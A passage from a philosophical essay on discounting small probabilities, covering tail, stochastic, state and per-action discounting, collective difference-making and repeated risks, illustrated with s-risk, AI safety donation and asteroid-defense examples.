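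A defender of resolute choice can say that its purpose is to carry out good plans whose later steps look bad in isolation. Kosonen replies that some steps are too unreasonable for any plan to justify. She also imagines an agent who can commit to B before learning whether the 2% event has happened. A discounter would commit, turning down free information to bind herself to a terrible gamble. Kosonen admits that a critic may find this argument circular, since calling the commitment irrational may just be another way of calling the original preference irrational.

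Kosonen points out that maximizing expected value with unbounded utilities also makes an agent vulnerable to money pumps, because it violates versions of Independence that involve infinitely many outcomes. But the discounter's violation needs only three possible outcomes, and it gets worse as the ignored loss gets larger.

### Cumulative probabilities without a threshold

Using the probability of an outcome at least as good or as bad as a given one doesn't require a threshold. Rank-dependent theories use these probabilities to represent attitudes to risk. The best-known is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which develops earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. Besides a utility function u, each agent has a risk function r, which converts probabilities into weights. The value of a prospect is

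Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] · u(x)

where P≥x is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x and P>x is the probability of a better one. If r(p) = p, the weights are ordinary probabilities and the formula gives expected utility. The function must start at r(0) = 0, end at r(1) = 1 and increase all the way between them.

With r(p) = p², for example, the agent is risk-averse. A 1% chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and she values the twenty losses of 1 to 20 at about −0.209, twice the expected value. With r(p) = √p, she is risk-seeking. The same 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.5%, and she values the losses at about −0.053.

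Neither agent gives any possible outcome a weight of zero. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a gamble that pays y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) · u(y). However small p is, r(p) is above zero, so if utility has no limit, a large enough y makes the gamble as valuable as one likes. The same applies to losses. Buchak's theory therefore avoids fanaticism only if utility has a limit, even though it allows an agent to be far more or less cautious than expected value does.

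Beckstead and Thomas also show that Tail Discounting is an extreme case of a rank-dependent theory. Its risk function is infinitesimally close to 0 for probabilities up to the threshold t, infinitesimally close to 1 for probabilities within t of 1, and linear in between. The weights in the tails are positive but too small to do anything except break ties. Tail Discounting has more theoretical support than per-scenario discounting, since some of the arguments for rank-dependent theories also support it, and it satisfies the dominance principle that per-scenario discounting violates. In discussing the St. Petersburg game, Buchak mentions, without endorsing, the possibility of giving extreme outcomes no weight at all. That version would lose the tie-breaker and with it the guarantee of dominance. The risk function could also bend more smoothly near t, which Beckstead and Thomas think might be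 more natural but would leave all their objections standing.

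## Applying the threshold to states of the world or to the difference an action makes

A follower of Tail Discounting or Stochastic Discounting evaluates one option at a time, so she can ignore an event under one option and count the same event under another. She can avoid this by applying the threshold to states of the world, which stay the same whichever option she chooses. Kosonen calls this rule State Discounting. Under it, she ignores every state with a probability below t, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If two options tie, she compares them again with every state included.

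Kosonen's earlier pair of prospects shows the benefit. Suppose a random number from 1 to 100 determines what both prospects pay. A and B each pay $10 on numbers 1 to 49, $100 on 51 and nothing on 52 to 100. On number 50, A pays $10 and B pays $100. An agent with a threshold of 3% who discounts each outcome separately prefers A, even though A pays less than B on number 50 and the same on every other number. Under State Discounting, she ignores numbers 50 and 51 for both prospects, finds that they tie, and breaks the tie in favor of B.

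She still has to decide what counts as one state. Each number has a probability of 1%, so she would ignore them all if she treated each as a separate state. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem, and suggests merging states if each option's outcome is equally good in all of them. The numbers 1 to 49 then form a single state. In the invented s-risk example, an agent choosing between doing nothing and taking a precaution that blocks all twenty variants can merge the variants into one state with a probability of 1%, and she counts that state.

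As with outcomes, the merging fails when the results differ slightly, because each slightly different loss becomes a separate state. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which a player receives K dollars, where K is a random whole number from −1 to some large N. If N is 998, there are a thousand possible results, each with a probability of 0.1%, and only one of them is a loss, of one dollar. A player who ignores states with a probability below 0.5% still has none left to consider.

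### Three ways of dividing states

Whether two states give equally good results depends on which options the agent is comparing. Kosonen distinguishes three versions of the rule:

- Pairwise State Discounting, in which the agent compares two options at a time and divides the states afresh for each pair.
- Set-Dependent State Discounting, in which she divides the states once, by looking at all the available options together.
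- Baseline State Discounting, in which she compares each option separately with doing nothing.

A random number from 1 to 100 again shows the trouble with comparing options in pairs. The threshold is now 2%.

| Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 lead to the same results, so they form one state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count. She prefers A, at $20, to B, at $10. When she compares B with C, number 1 is a state of its own with a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and prefers B, at $10, to C, at $1. When she compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays different amounts on them, so she ignores both and prefers C, at $1, to A, at nothing. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and if all three are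 available she has no best option.

The 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20 to her when the alternative is B and nothing when the alternative is C. By ordinary expected value, A is worth $20, C $10.99 and B $10, so the prospects themselves do not explain the cycle.

When A, B and C are all available, Set-Dependent State Discounting treats numbers 1 and 2 as separate states, so the agent ignores both and chooses B. If C is withdrawn, she switches to A, even though she would not have chosen C. This violates Contraction Consistency, the principle that an option worth choosing from a larger set is still worth choosing when other options are removed.

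Both versions also make the value of a prospect depend on which events lead to which prizes. Kosonen illustrates this with two coins that can land on their edges. Prospect A pays $10 if the first coin lands on heads (50%), nothing on tails (49%) and $100 on the edge (1%). Prospect B pays the same prizes for the same results on a second coin, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. With a threshold of 3%, the agent ignores every state in which either coin lands on its edge. A then gives a slightly better chance of $10, so she values it at $5.05 and B at $5.

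These prospects have the same prizes and probabilities as those at the start of this section. She preferred B when one random number determined both outcomes. Her preference for A violates Stochastic Dominance, which favors an option if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. B has the same chance as A of paying at least $10 and twice the chance of paying $100.

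### How a dominated option can win

An agent who compares each option with doing nothing avoids cycles, because each option gets a single value that doesn't depend on the others. But she can choose an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years, and two space programs with the same small cost might help humanity survive longer. The threshold is just above 2%.

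| Event | Probability | Survival under Program 1 | Survival under Program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| E₂ | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| E₃ | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| E₄ | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Under Program 1, E₂ and E₃ both lead to five billion years, so they form one state with a probability of 2%. The agent ignores it, rescales the remaining probabilities, and values the program at about 1.03 billion years before subtracting its cost. Under Program 2, E₂ leads to two billion years and joins E₁ in a state with a probability of 4%. She ignores only E₃ and values the program at about 1.04 billion years.

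She therefore chooses Program 2, although Program 1 does at least as well in every event and adds three billion years in E₂. That improvement puts E₂ into a group too improbable for her to count.

A discounter could discard dominated options before applying the threshold. Kosonen thinks this looks ad hoc, though she grants that some people may accept a less simple theory if it fits their intuitions better. Discarding dominated options first also brings back the cycles. Suppose a third program, at the same cost, would guarantee that humanity survives for 1.035 billion years. The agent prefers Program 2 to this certain gain, the certain gain to Program 1, and Program 1 to Program 2, because Program 1 dominates Program 2.

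Barrett argues that some objections to moderate views count only against particular versions of them. The violations of dominance could be objections of this kind, since the absolute form of Stochastic Discounting avoids them. But those who accept that form give up the idea that an agent may ignore very small changes in probability as well as very small probabilities, which has led some discounters to apply the threshold to states.

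### The No Difference Argument

That idea matters most to someone deciding whether to help prevent a catastrophe. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) defends longtermism, the view that the far future matters most morally, against the claim that discounting undermines it. One argument she answers, the No Difference Argument, holds that an individual is so unlikely to change whether a catastrophe happens that they should ignore the chance of doing so.

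The argument depends on dividing the possibilities into three states:

1. The catastrophe happens whatever she does.
2. The catastrophe happens if she does nothing, but not if she acts.
3. The catastrophe doesn't happen whatever she does.

Her action changes the result only in state 2. Per-action discounting is the special case of State Discounting in which she compares the probability of state 2 with t. If her action could also cause a catastrophe, she would need a fourth state and would compare its probability with t too.

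Kosonen imagines a donor who can give $10,000 either to a malaria charity, which will save about two lives, or to research on AI safety. Kosonen assumes a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction within a hundred years, and assumes that $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that chance. The billion dollars would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and the donor's share would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. If her threshold for ignoring small probabilities is higher than 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the possibility that her gift prevents the catastrophe. AI research then looks no better to her than doing nothing, and she gives to the malaria charity.

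The assumptions come from a 2021 paper by Greaves and MacAskill, and the survey of AI experts that Kosonen cites in support dates from 2018, so they illustrate the argument but shouldn't guide anyone's giving today. Kosonen makes similar calculations for two other causes, and the choice of threshold changes which of the three a donor ignores.

| Cause | Reduction in risk from $10,000 | Buffon's threshold (1 in 10,000) | Monton's threshold (about 1 in 2 quadrillion) |
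|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | counted |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | ignored | counted |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignored | ignored |

A donor who follows the No Difference Argument therefore needs a threshold about 200,000 times higher than Monton's to dismiss all three. With a threshold as high as Buffon's, she would have to ignore almost everything private donors do about rare disasters.

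Kosonen objects that the three states are an arbitrary division. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, and the argument gives no reason for treating them as one. If the donor divides states by how good their results are, as Kosonen suggests for State Discounting generally, she may ignore even a large chance of making a difference. In an invented example, an action has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe, spread evenly over 101 scenarios that differ slightly in badness. Each scenario has a probability of about 0.495%, so an agent with a threshold of 0.5% ignores the whole 50% chance.

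A defender could reply that the three-way division isn't arbitrary at all. An agent deciding whether to act wants to know whether acting would change anything, and the three states answer that question directly. This seems a better reason than any the discounter had for dividing routes by cause. But the three-way division leads to a cycle of its own. Kosonen gives an example with a threshold of 2%:

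| Option | Chance of an AI catastrophe | Lives saved now |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Mixed AI safety | 4% | 1 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |

The agent prefers pure AI safety to the malaria charity because the difference in risk, 2 percentage points, is large enough to count. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed option, and the mixed option to pure AI safety, because each of those differences is only 1 point, so she ignores it and chooses the option that saves more lives now.

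If all three options are available and she divides the states by comparing them all, she ignores both 1-point steps and chooses the malaria charity. Adding the compromise makes her ignore a reduction in risk that she would otherwise have paid for. The same could happen with the twenty routes. Suppose she can block any number of them, in a fixed order, for 5 units each. Each route then makes a difference between two of her options, so each is a separate state with a probability of 0.05%. She ignores all twenty and blocks none, although she would pay 100 units to block them all if her only other option were to do nothing.

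### Testing the total and testing the difference

Most real precautions against s-risks would slightly lower the probability of many routes. Suppose a precaution cuts the probability of every variant by a tenth, from 0.05% to 0.045%, so the total falls from 1% to 0.9%. Each variant would still cause a loss of one million units, and taking the precaution requires giving up 100 units. An agent who applies the threshold to the total counts the risk with or without the precaution. She accepts the precaution because it lowers her expected loss from 10,000 to 9,000. An agent who applies the threshold to the difference declines, because the change of 0.1 percentage points is only a fifth of t.

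The table shows the most each agent would pay for various reductions. The column for the total assumes that the agent ignores the total entirely once it falls below t, as under Stochastic Discounting or the simple version of Tail Discounting.

| Change in the total probability | Maximizing expected value | Testing the total | Testing the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.9% (every route cut by a tenth) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
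| 1% to 0.75% (one family ended) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1% to 0% (all four families ended) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% to 0.49% | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 0.49% to 0% | 4,900 | 0 | 0 |

Ending one family of routes lowers the total probability by 0.25 percentage points, so an agent who applies the threshold to the difference her action makes would pay nothing for it. Ending all four lowers it by one point, and she would pay up to 10,000 units for that. She would therefore refuse four separate precautions, one for each family, at 25 units each, but buy the same four as a package for 100 units, even though the total price and the total reduction in risk are the same.

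She therefore needs a rule for what counts as one action. In "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis points out that people can slice a measure for reducing risk into pieces that are each too small to count. He roughly estimates from British figures that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. That is less than a tenth of Buffon's threshold, so a follower of Buffon who tests each crossing separately would never look. A charity's grant raises the same problem, since its staff could describe it as one decision or as a hundred payments.

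An agent who applies the threshold to the difference an action makes won't accept a large certain loss to lower the probability by one part in a trillion, whereas a follower of Tail Discounting will when the total is safely above t. This is an advantage for someone who objects to fanaticism because it gives up something certain for a minute change in the odds, though the test on the difference also leads to the cycles.

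### The jump at the threshold

The last two rows of the table show a different fault in the test on the total. An agent whose estimate is 0.5% counts an expected loss of 5,000. A precaution that lowers the estimate to 0.49% removes that whole loss from her calculation, so she would give up as much as 5,000 for it. She would give up only 100 for an equally large reduction from 0.51% to 0.5%. Once below the threshold, she would give up nothing for any further reduction, even one that eliminated the remaining 0.49%.

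The jump also affects how much risk she chooses to remove. Suppose one precaution would lower the total from 1% to 0.49% and use 100 units, while another would lower it to zero and use 101. She treats both as making the future safe, so she chooses the first, which saves one unit but leaves an expected loss of 4,900. Her tie-breaker doesn't apply because the options differ by one unit.

Tail Discounting, one of the rules from the previous section, avoids the jump. If an agent follows it and cuts exactly 0.5% from each end of every prospect, she counts only the part of the risk above t. Her expected loss therefore falls smoothly as the total risk falls, from about 5,050 at 1%, to about 101 at 0.51%, to zero at 0.5%. She has no extra reason to take the last step across the threshold. But she gives no weight to reductions below it, so she too would choose the precaution that stops at 0.49%.

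### Counting changes from a baseline

Kosonen describes a version of Stochastic Discounting, Baseline Stochastic Discounting, that applies the threshold to the difference an option makes instead. The agent considers how much better or worse than the status quo each option could make things. She then adds up these gains and losses in the same steps as in the absolute version, with the same cut-off at t.

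The precaution that cuts the probability of every route by a tenth offers a 0.1% chance of gaining a million units and otherwise a loss of 100. Someone who applies the threshold to the difference her action makes ignores the gain and declines. A follower of the absolute version accepts, because he looks at how badly the world could turn out under each option.

The two versions also differ when the total is near the threshold. A follower of the absolute version would pay 5,000 to lower the total from 0.5% to 0.49%, whereas a follower of the baseline version would pay nothing for so small a change. The baseline version has a jump too, but it depends on how much an action changes the total, not on where the total starts. Its follower would pay 5,000 to lower the total from 1% to 0.5% but nothing to lower it from 1% to 0.51%, or from 90% to 89.6%.

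This version has some advantages. Someone who follows it groups gains by size, so she doesn't ignore the routes just because they differ slightly. If the twenty losses run from 999,991 to 1,000,010 and a precaution blocks them all, she still values it at almost 10,000, whereas someone who divided states by their exact results would value it at nothing. She can also disregard wild animals on distant planets and the happiness of past generations, which followers of the absolute version may have to consider. Kosonen thinks the baseline version fits the original motive for discounting better, since a follower of the absolute version sometimes lets a tiny chance of a huge loss decide what she does.

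The drawback, Kosonen notes, is that the baseline version must sometimes violate Stochastic Dominance. Comparing two policies shows how this could happen with s-risks. The first is the precaution that gives up 100 units to cut the probability of every route by a tenth, which leaves a 0.9% chance of losing a million. The second gives up 200 units and ends all twenty routes, but opens new ones with a total probability of 0.9%, which would cause the same loss in futures where none of the old routes would have happened.

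| | Chance of catastrophe afterwards | Cost | Value under the baseline version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting every route by a tenth | 0.9% | 100 | about −100 |
| Replacing the old routes with new ones | 0.9% | 200 | about +800 |

Replacing the routes changes the result in many more futures than cutting them does. It brings a 1% chance of a gain and a 0.9% chance of a loss. The agent counts both because they are above t, and the expected gain exceeds the expected loss by more than the policy costs. Cutting the routes changes the result with a probability below t, so she ignores the benefit. She therefore pays twice as much to replace the routes, even though cutting them would leave the same chance of the same catastrophe.

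### Reasons for caring only about one's own difference

One reason to apply the threshold to the difference an action makes is that someone may have a rough idea of how likely astronomical suffering is but almost no idea how much her donation would change that likelihood. Rethink Priorities argues that an agent may treat a tiny probability as zero when her evidence is too coarse to distinguish it from zero. The donor's figure of 1 in 10 billion comes from multiplying several guesses, so this could easily apply to it.

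But this is a reason to ignore only poorly known differences, and some small differences are well known. An engineer may know precisely how much error-correcting memory reduces the chance that a cosmic ray alters a program. Rethink Priorities also admits that ignoring an uncertain chance of averting a disaster can seem reckless when the worst that acting could do is waste some money. It finds rounding down more acceptable when an action could do serious harm as well as good. Alignment research may be an example, since Tomasik worries that it might make a near miss more likely.

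Another reason to apply the threshold to the difference an action makes is that a person is responsible for what she does, not for the whole state of the world. So perhaps she should consider only the risks that her own action changes. Mintz-Woo (2016) gives an argument in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting* that could support this, but he uses "probability discounting" to mean multiplying an outcome's value by its probability, not ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold.

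He distinguishes causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which he explains in terms of praise and blame. If someone's grocery list happens to inspire a biologist to develop a new kind of guava, the person who wrote the list is causally responsible for the guava, but it would be odd to praise her for it. Causal responsibility extends to everything that follows from an act, whereas moral responsibility comes in degrees.

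Mintz-Woo thinks a person's degree of moral responsibility for an effect depends on how probable she believed it to be. His example is Tamara, a student who mixes two chemicals that explode and cause serious damage. In one version she has copied her instructions from a reliable textbook and thinks an explosion very unlikely. In another she knows that she wasn't paying attention when she took her notes. The explosion is the same, but she is more to blame in the second version, only because she would have given it a higher probability. He adds that a person may rationally ignore whatever she isn't morally responsible for when deliberating. It follows that she may reduce the weight of each outcome to match its probability.

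He also considers the objection that Tamara should have checked. He replies that failing to check is a separate act, and that she is responsible for it to the extent that she thought checking would have prevented the damage.

In his reply to Caney, Mintz-Woo gives a further reason for applying the threshold to actions. Caney argues that, in cases such as climate change, people should treat a highly probable violation of human rights as if it were certain. Mintz-Woo replies that each person's emissions add almost nothing to the probability, which is high only for the practice as a whole. Driving as a whole also makes deaths highly probable, yet few people would conclude that nobody may drive. He thinks a test on the whole practice is too coarse to weigh the small risk of one journey against its small benefit.

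But none of this supports a threshold. On Mintz-Woo's account, Tamara has less responsibility when she thinks an explosion is unlikely, but she still has some. Per-action discounting also requires that responsibility disappear below t, and his examples give no reason to think it does. With a threshold of 0.5%, Tamara could ignore a 0.4% chance of destroying the school for the sake of a trivial convenience. She could also skip the check if the chance that it would reveal a mistake was below 0.5%.

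Someone whose project added 0.4 percentage points to the probability of astronomical suffering would have the same permission, whether the total was 0.1% or 50% before she started. The people who would suffer have no reason to care whether the increase came from a project above the threshold or below it.

Mintz-Woo thinks rounding small probabilities down to zero is more defensible for individuals than for groups, because considering every remote possibility would be too much work for one person. But he advises individuals to resist the habit when the stakes are high, and says social and political decision-makers should always try to avoid it. Decisions about s-risks have extremely high stakes, and governments, companies and foundations make many of them. Someone who accepted his argument would therefore multiply the donor's 1 in 10 billion chance by the value at stake, as an agent who maximizes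 expected value does.

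## Counting many people's actions, or one person's choices over time, together

When one donor ignores a catastrophe because her gift would barely change its probability, others usually do the same. If thousands of donors reason this way, they may leave in place a danger that they could have removed together. Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A theory faces what he called an Each-We Dilemma if a group can do worse by the theory's own standards when each member does better by them. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get a bad result because each pursues her own interests, but Kosonen points out that in an Each-We Dilemma even impartial altruists who accept the same moral theory can end up choosing what that theory ranks as worse.

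In the same book, Parfit lists neglecting tiny chances among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He thinks people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when they may affect very many people or when the same chance will arise very many times. Voting is a standard example. One vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but a decisive vote would affect millions of people, so the expected benefit of voting can still be large.

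Kagan (2011) describes the general pattern, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. Like Parfit, many writers reply by appealing to expected benefits. Kosonen notes that someone who discounts small probabilities can't give this reply, because they set the chance of casting the decisive vote to zero before calculating the expected benefit.

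### One asteroid and many asteroids

Kosonen gives two cases in which discounters let an avoidable disaster happen. In one, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defense systems could try to stop it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success, and they would probably succeed if enough of them tried. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.4% chance of success, and the discounting threshold t is 0.5%. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98.2%. But each operator's shot has at most a 0.4% chance of making the difference, so every operator ignores that chance and saves the cost, and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

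The other case, which Kosonen puts in a footnote, is closer to the problem of many routes to astronomical suffering. Many asteroids are approaching, each is unlikely to hit, and each defense system can target only one. Suppose there are 1,000 asteroids, each with an independent 0.4% chance of hitting, and each system's operator can stop her asteroid for certain by giving up 10 units. One collision would cause a loss of one million units, and further collisions would add nothing. The chance of at least one collision is again about 98.2%. Each operator ignores the 0.4% chance that her asteroid will hit and keeps her 10 units. Together they could have given up 10,000 units to prevent an expected loss of about 982,000.

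The twenty routes produce the same dilemma if twenty organizations can each block one route for 5 units. Each route has a probability of 0.05%, so each organization ignores its own, and nobody spends the 100 units that would have removed an expected loss of 10,000.

An operator who maximizes expected value stops her asteroid whatever the others do. If nobody else acts, she lowers the chance of a collision by about 0.007 percentage points, because some other asteroid will probably hit anyway, and this reduction is worth 73 units. If everyone else acts, she removes the remaining 0.4% chance of a collision, which is worth 4,000 units. What a discounter does depends on what she compares with t.

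| What each operator compares with t = 0.5% | Its size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that her own asteroid hits | 0.4% | Nobody acts |
| Her effect on the chance of any collision | 0.007 to 0.4 points | Nobody acts |
| The chance of any collision, given what others have done so far | 98.2% at the start | All but the last operator act |

The last operator in the bottom row faces a total of 0.4%, so she declines. Testing the total therefore nearly solves the case with many asteroids. It can fail when there is only one, because whether the group saves the Earth then depends on what its members expect of one another. Tail Discounting ignores the best outcomes as well as the worst. If an operator who follows it expects nobody else to fire, she ignores the 0.4% chance that her shot saves the Earth and doesn't fire. If she expects even one other operator to fire, the two shots together give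 a chance of about 0.8%, which she doesn't ignore, so she fires too.

### Collective Difference-Making

Kosonen argues that discounters can avoid these dilemmas only by accepting a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making. It requires an agent to consider other people's choices and whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She offers two interpretations of the principle.

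One way to avoid these dilemmas is for each person to lower the threshold below which she ignores probabilities. A donor with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing an AI catastrophe would need a threshold a million times lower than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. The more people share a task, the smaller each person's contribution becomes, so a threshold low enough for every shared task might exclude almost nothing.

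On the other interpretation, people keep their threshold but compare it with the total probability across everyone's choices. If the total is above t, none of them may discount. Each person reasons as though she faced all the choices herself, one after another. This raises the probability the donor compares with her threshold from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100,000, the estimated effect of a billion dollars. Kosonen calls the estimate conservative and thinks the group's chance is plausibly non-negligible. But 1 in 100,000 is only a tenth of Buffon's threshold, so anyone using his threshold would have to ignore even the whole group's effort unless the true effect were at least ten times larger.

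Pooling helps only if the gambles are sufficiently independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10^100) who all face Pascal's mugger. If they all pay, the chance that any of them receives the thousand quadrillion happy days is still tiny, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. Under Collective Difference-Making, they may therefore all keep their money. Likewise, if all 1,000 asteroid defenses shared one guidance design with a 0.4% chance of working at all, firing every system would still give only a 0.4% chance of success. Routes to astronomical suffering that all depend on the same improbable precondition also have a small combined probability, however many people work on them.

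A discounter also needs a reason to count chances that aren't hers. Kosonen describes several:

- Groups may have reasons of their own to make things better, and their members may then have reasons to do their part. Parfit held that an act which harms nobody can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.
- A person can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a vote can help a candidate win, even if the election won't turn on it, as long as the result is still open and depends partly on whether enough people vote.
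- Rule-consequentialism tells people to follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best results, and a rule of trying to stop asteroids would presumably be among them.
- Evidential decision theory judges an act by the results one should expect given that one chooses it. If the other operators think as she does, an operator's decision to fire is evidence that they will fire too.

None of these arguments settles the matter. Kosonen is unsure whether Nefsky would apply her view to the asteroid case, since each shot has its own small chance of success whatever the others do. The evidential argument fails if the operators think differently from one another, because one operator's choice is then weak evidence of what the others will choose. If reasons can belong to groups, we still need an account of which groups have them.

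Deciding whom to count is the hardest part of the principle. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals or intelligent aliens should be included. She imagines many planets, each with one asteroid approaching and one defense system that will probably miss. At least one planet will probably survive if they all try, but none will if each discounts its own small chance. If they count one another, though, what the people of Earth should do depends on whether strangers in distant galaxies face asteroids. Kosonen thinks an agent who counts fewer people will face more dilemmas with those she leaves out, while counting more people makes her choices depend more on remote facts. With enough people in the total, she may hardly ever discount anything.

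She may also have no idea how many others face similar choices, and the principle can then become circular. Suppose she thinks there is a tiny chance that countless others do. If she ignores that chance, she assumes that few others face such choices, which justifies ignoring it, but if she takes it seriously, she counts many others, which justifies taking it seriously.

### One person's repeated risks

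The same problem arises for one person over time. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that an agent who ignores each small risk can bring almost certain disaster on herself. Suppose that someone who ignores risks below a threshold of 0.5% is offered a trivial pleasure each day at a 0.4% risk of death. She accepts every time. Her chance of dying is 63% over 250 offers and 98.2% over 1,000, for the same reason that 1,000 asteroids make a collision almost certain.

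Pruss considers this accumulation the biggest objection to discounting. He adds that everyone should assign a non-negligible probability to living forever. An immortal who kept refusing small chances of a gigantic benefit, because each was negligible, would almost certainly miss a benefit she could almost certainly have had.

Smith and Monton reply that an agent must judge relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability over the series is at or above the threshold, she may not discount the probability in any single choice. So the person who receives daily offers should refuse from the first day. Kosonen notes that this reply assumes that rational agents can commit themselves to future choices. On the 1,000th day, the remaining risk is only 0.4%, and her earlier plan is her only reason to refuse. Sticking to such a plan is resolute choice, which can also commit a discounter to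 a terrible gamble.

Judging choices together can give people reason not to discount small probabilities at all. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value when they consider each decision as part of a larger series.

But some chances stay negligible even when they recur many times. Kosonen imagines that Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years for a billion years. Heads would create a vast number of happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. If Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Someone who maximizes expected value accepts every time if the prize is large enough. Someone who discounts negligible chances and judges the whole series together refuses, which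 almost certainly spares everyone on Earth a billion years of agony.

### What makes choices relevantly similar

Smith and Monton's reply depends on which choices an agent groups together. If only risks from the same activity are relevantly similar, she can take a 0.4% risk from each of a thousand different activities and ignore them all. If risks are similar whenever they threaten the same bad outcome, every risk of death belongs together. If they are similar whenever their probabilities are small, nearly everything she does belongs to one series, and the threshold excludes almost nothing.

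Even a single activity raises the question of how many repetitions to count together. A driver deciding whether to wear a seatbelt could judge the risk by the mile, the trip or the year. Suppose, with invented figures, that driving without one adds a 1 in 100 million chance of death per mile. The added risk is then 1 in 200,000 for a 500-mile trip and 1 in 8,000 for a year of 12,500 miles. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, she may ignore the risk for the mile and the trip but not for the year.

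A donor who tests each action separately would make a single gift of 100 units that ends all four families of routes, but would refuse to make four gifts of 25 units that each end one family. If she groups similar gifts, the result depends on which gifts she considers similar.

| How she groups the four gifts | Reduction from each group | Gifts she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Each gift alone | 0.25 points each | None |
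| Threats, near-miss alignment and simulated minds as technical work; sadistic agents as political work | 0.75 and 0.25 points | Three |
| Threats and sadistic agents as deliberate harm; the other two as accidents | 0.5 points each | All four |
| All four as work against astronomical suffering | 1 point | All four |

Each gift has the same price and benefit in every row. In these cases, appealing to relevant similarity moves the division problem from outcomes to actions. A discounter who was unsure whether to count four disasters or one is now unsure whether to count four gifts or one, and every grouping in the table reasonably describes what she is doing.

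The problem gets worse when the gifts are made one after another. If the donor groups all four gifts but counts only those still to come, she makes three and refuses the last, because only its 0.25 points remain to be counted. If she also counts the gifts she has already made, she makes the fourth, but a newcomer who could buy the same reduction at the same price would refuse. Kosonen leaves open whether four people with one gift each may count their gifts together because they face similar choices, or only if the others also refrain from discounting. If the others must refrain, and each person expects the others not to give, none of them will give.

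### Dividing a risk among the people who bear it

A discounter could also apply the threshold separately to each possible victim. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, argues that discounting for individuals can give a different result from discounting for the population. Her thesis gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, though someone will probably be hit. If the crowd has 1,000 people and there is a 50% chance that the bullet hits one of them, each person's risk is 0.05%, a tenth of the threshold t. A discounter would judge the shot better for each person, although it is clearly worse overall.

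This violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if a prospect is better for everyone, it is better overall. Kosonen concludes that discounters must reject the principle, since otherwise they would have to permit arbitrarily severe harms for the sake of trivial pleasures. Discounting each person's risk separately could also hide astronomical suffering. Suppose a new technology would slightly benefit each of 10^16 people but torment one in a thousand of them, chosen at random, for a total of 10^13 people. Each person's risk is 0.1%, a fifth of t, so each could discount it and welcome the technology.

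Kosonen uses the failure of Ex Ante Pareto to answer an argument by Jacob Nebel for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Nebel first argues that, for one possible person, a guaranteed life barely worth living is better than a small enough chance of a wonderful life and otherwise no life. He then uses a Pareto principle to extend this ranking to whole populations. He argues that if the principle holds for some number of people, adding one more person with the same prospects can't make it fail.

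Kosonen replies that adding one more person can make it fail, because the chances accumulate. Suppose each of several couples can have a child with a mediocre life for certain or take an independent 0.05% chance of a child with a wonderful life. The chance of at least one wonderful life is about 0.499% with ten couples and about 0.549% with eleven. A discounter whose threshold lies between these figures ignores the chance with ten couples but counts it with eleven. Kosonen assumes that a non-negligible chance of one wonderful life is better than any number of certain mediocre lives. So with eleven couples, the mediocre option is still better for each possible child but worse overall.

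She adds that each couple may still choose the mediocre life, however many others face the same choice, because parents may care about their own child rather than what is impartially best. The asteroid operators had to consider their choices together because they were trying to protect the world. So whether people should consider their choices together depends partly on whose good they are trying to promote.

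Barrington replies that Kosonen's view has worse implications than the conclusion it avoids. He calls it Superiority Discounting, because it combines discounting with Superiority, here the view that some number of great lives is better than any number of mediocre ones. He starts from the choice between a one-in-a-million chance of a great life (A) and a certain mediocre life (Z), where one in a million is just enough to count. The view favors A. He then changes the options step by step, without ever changing what the view recommends:

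1. He adds a possibility slightly less probable than one in a million in which Z also leads to a great life. The discounter ignores it.
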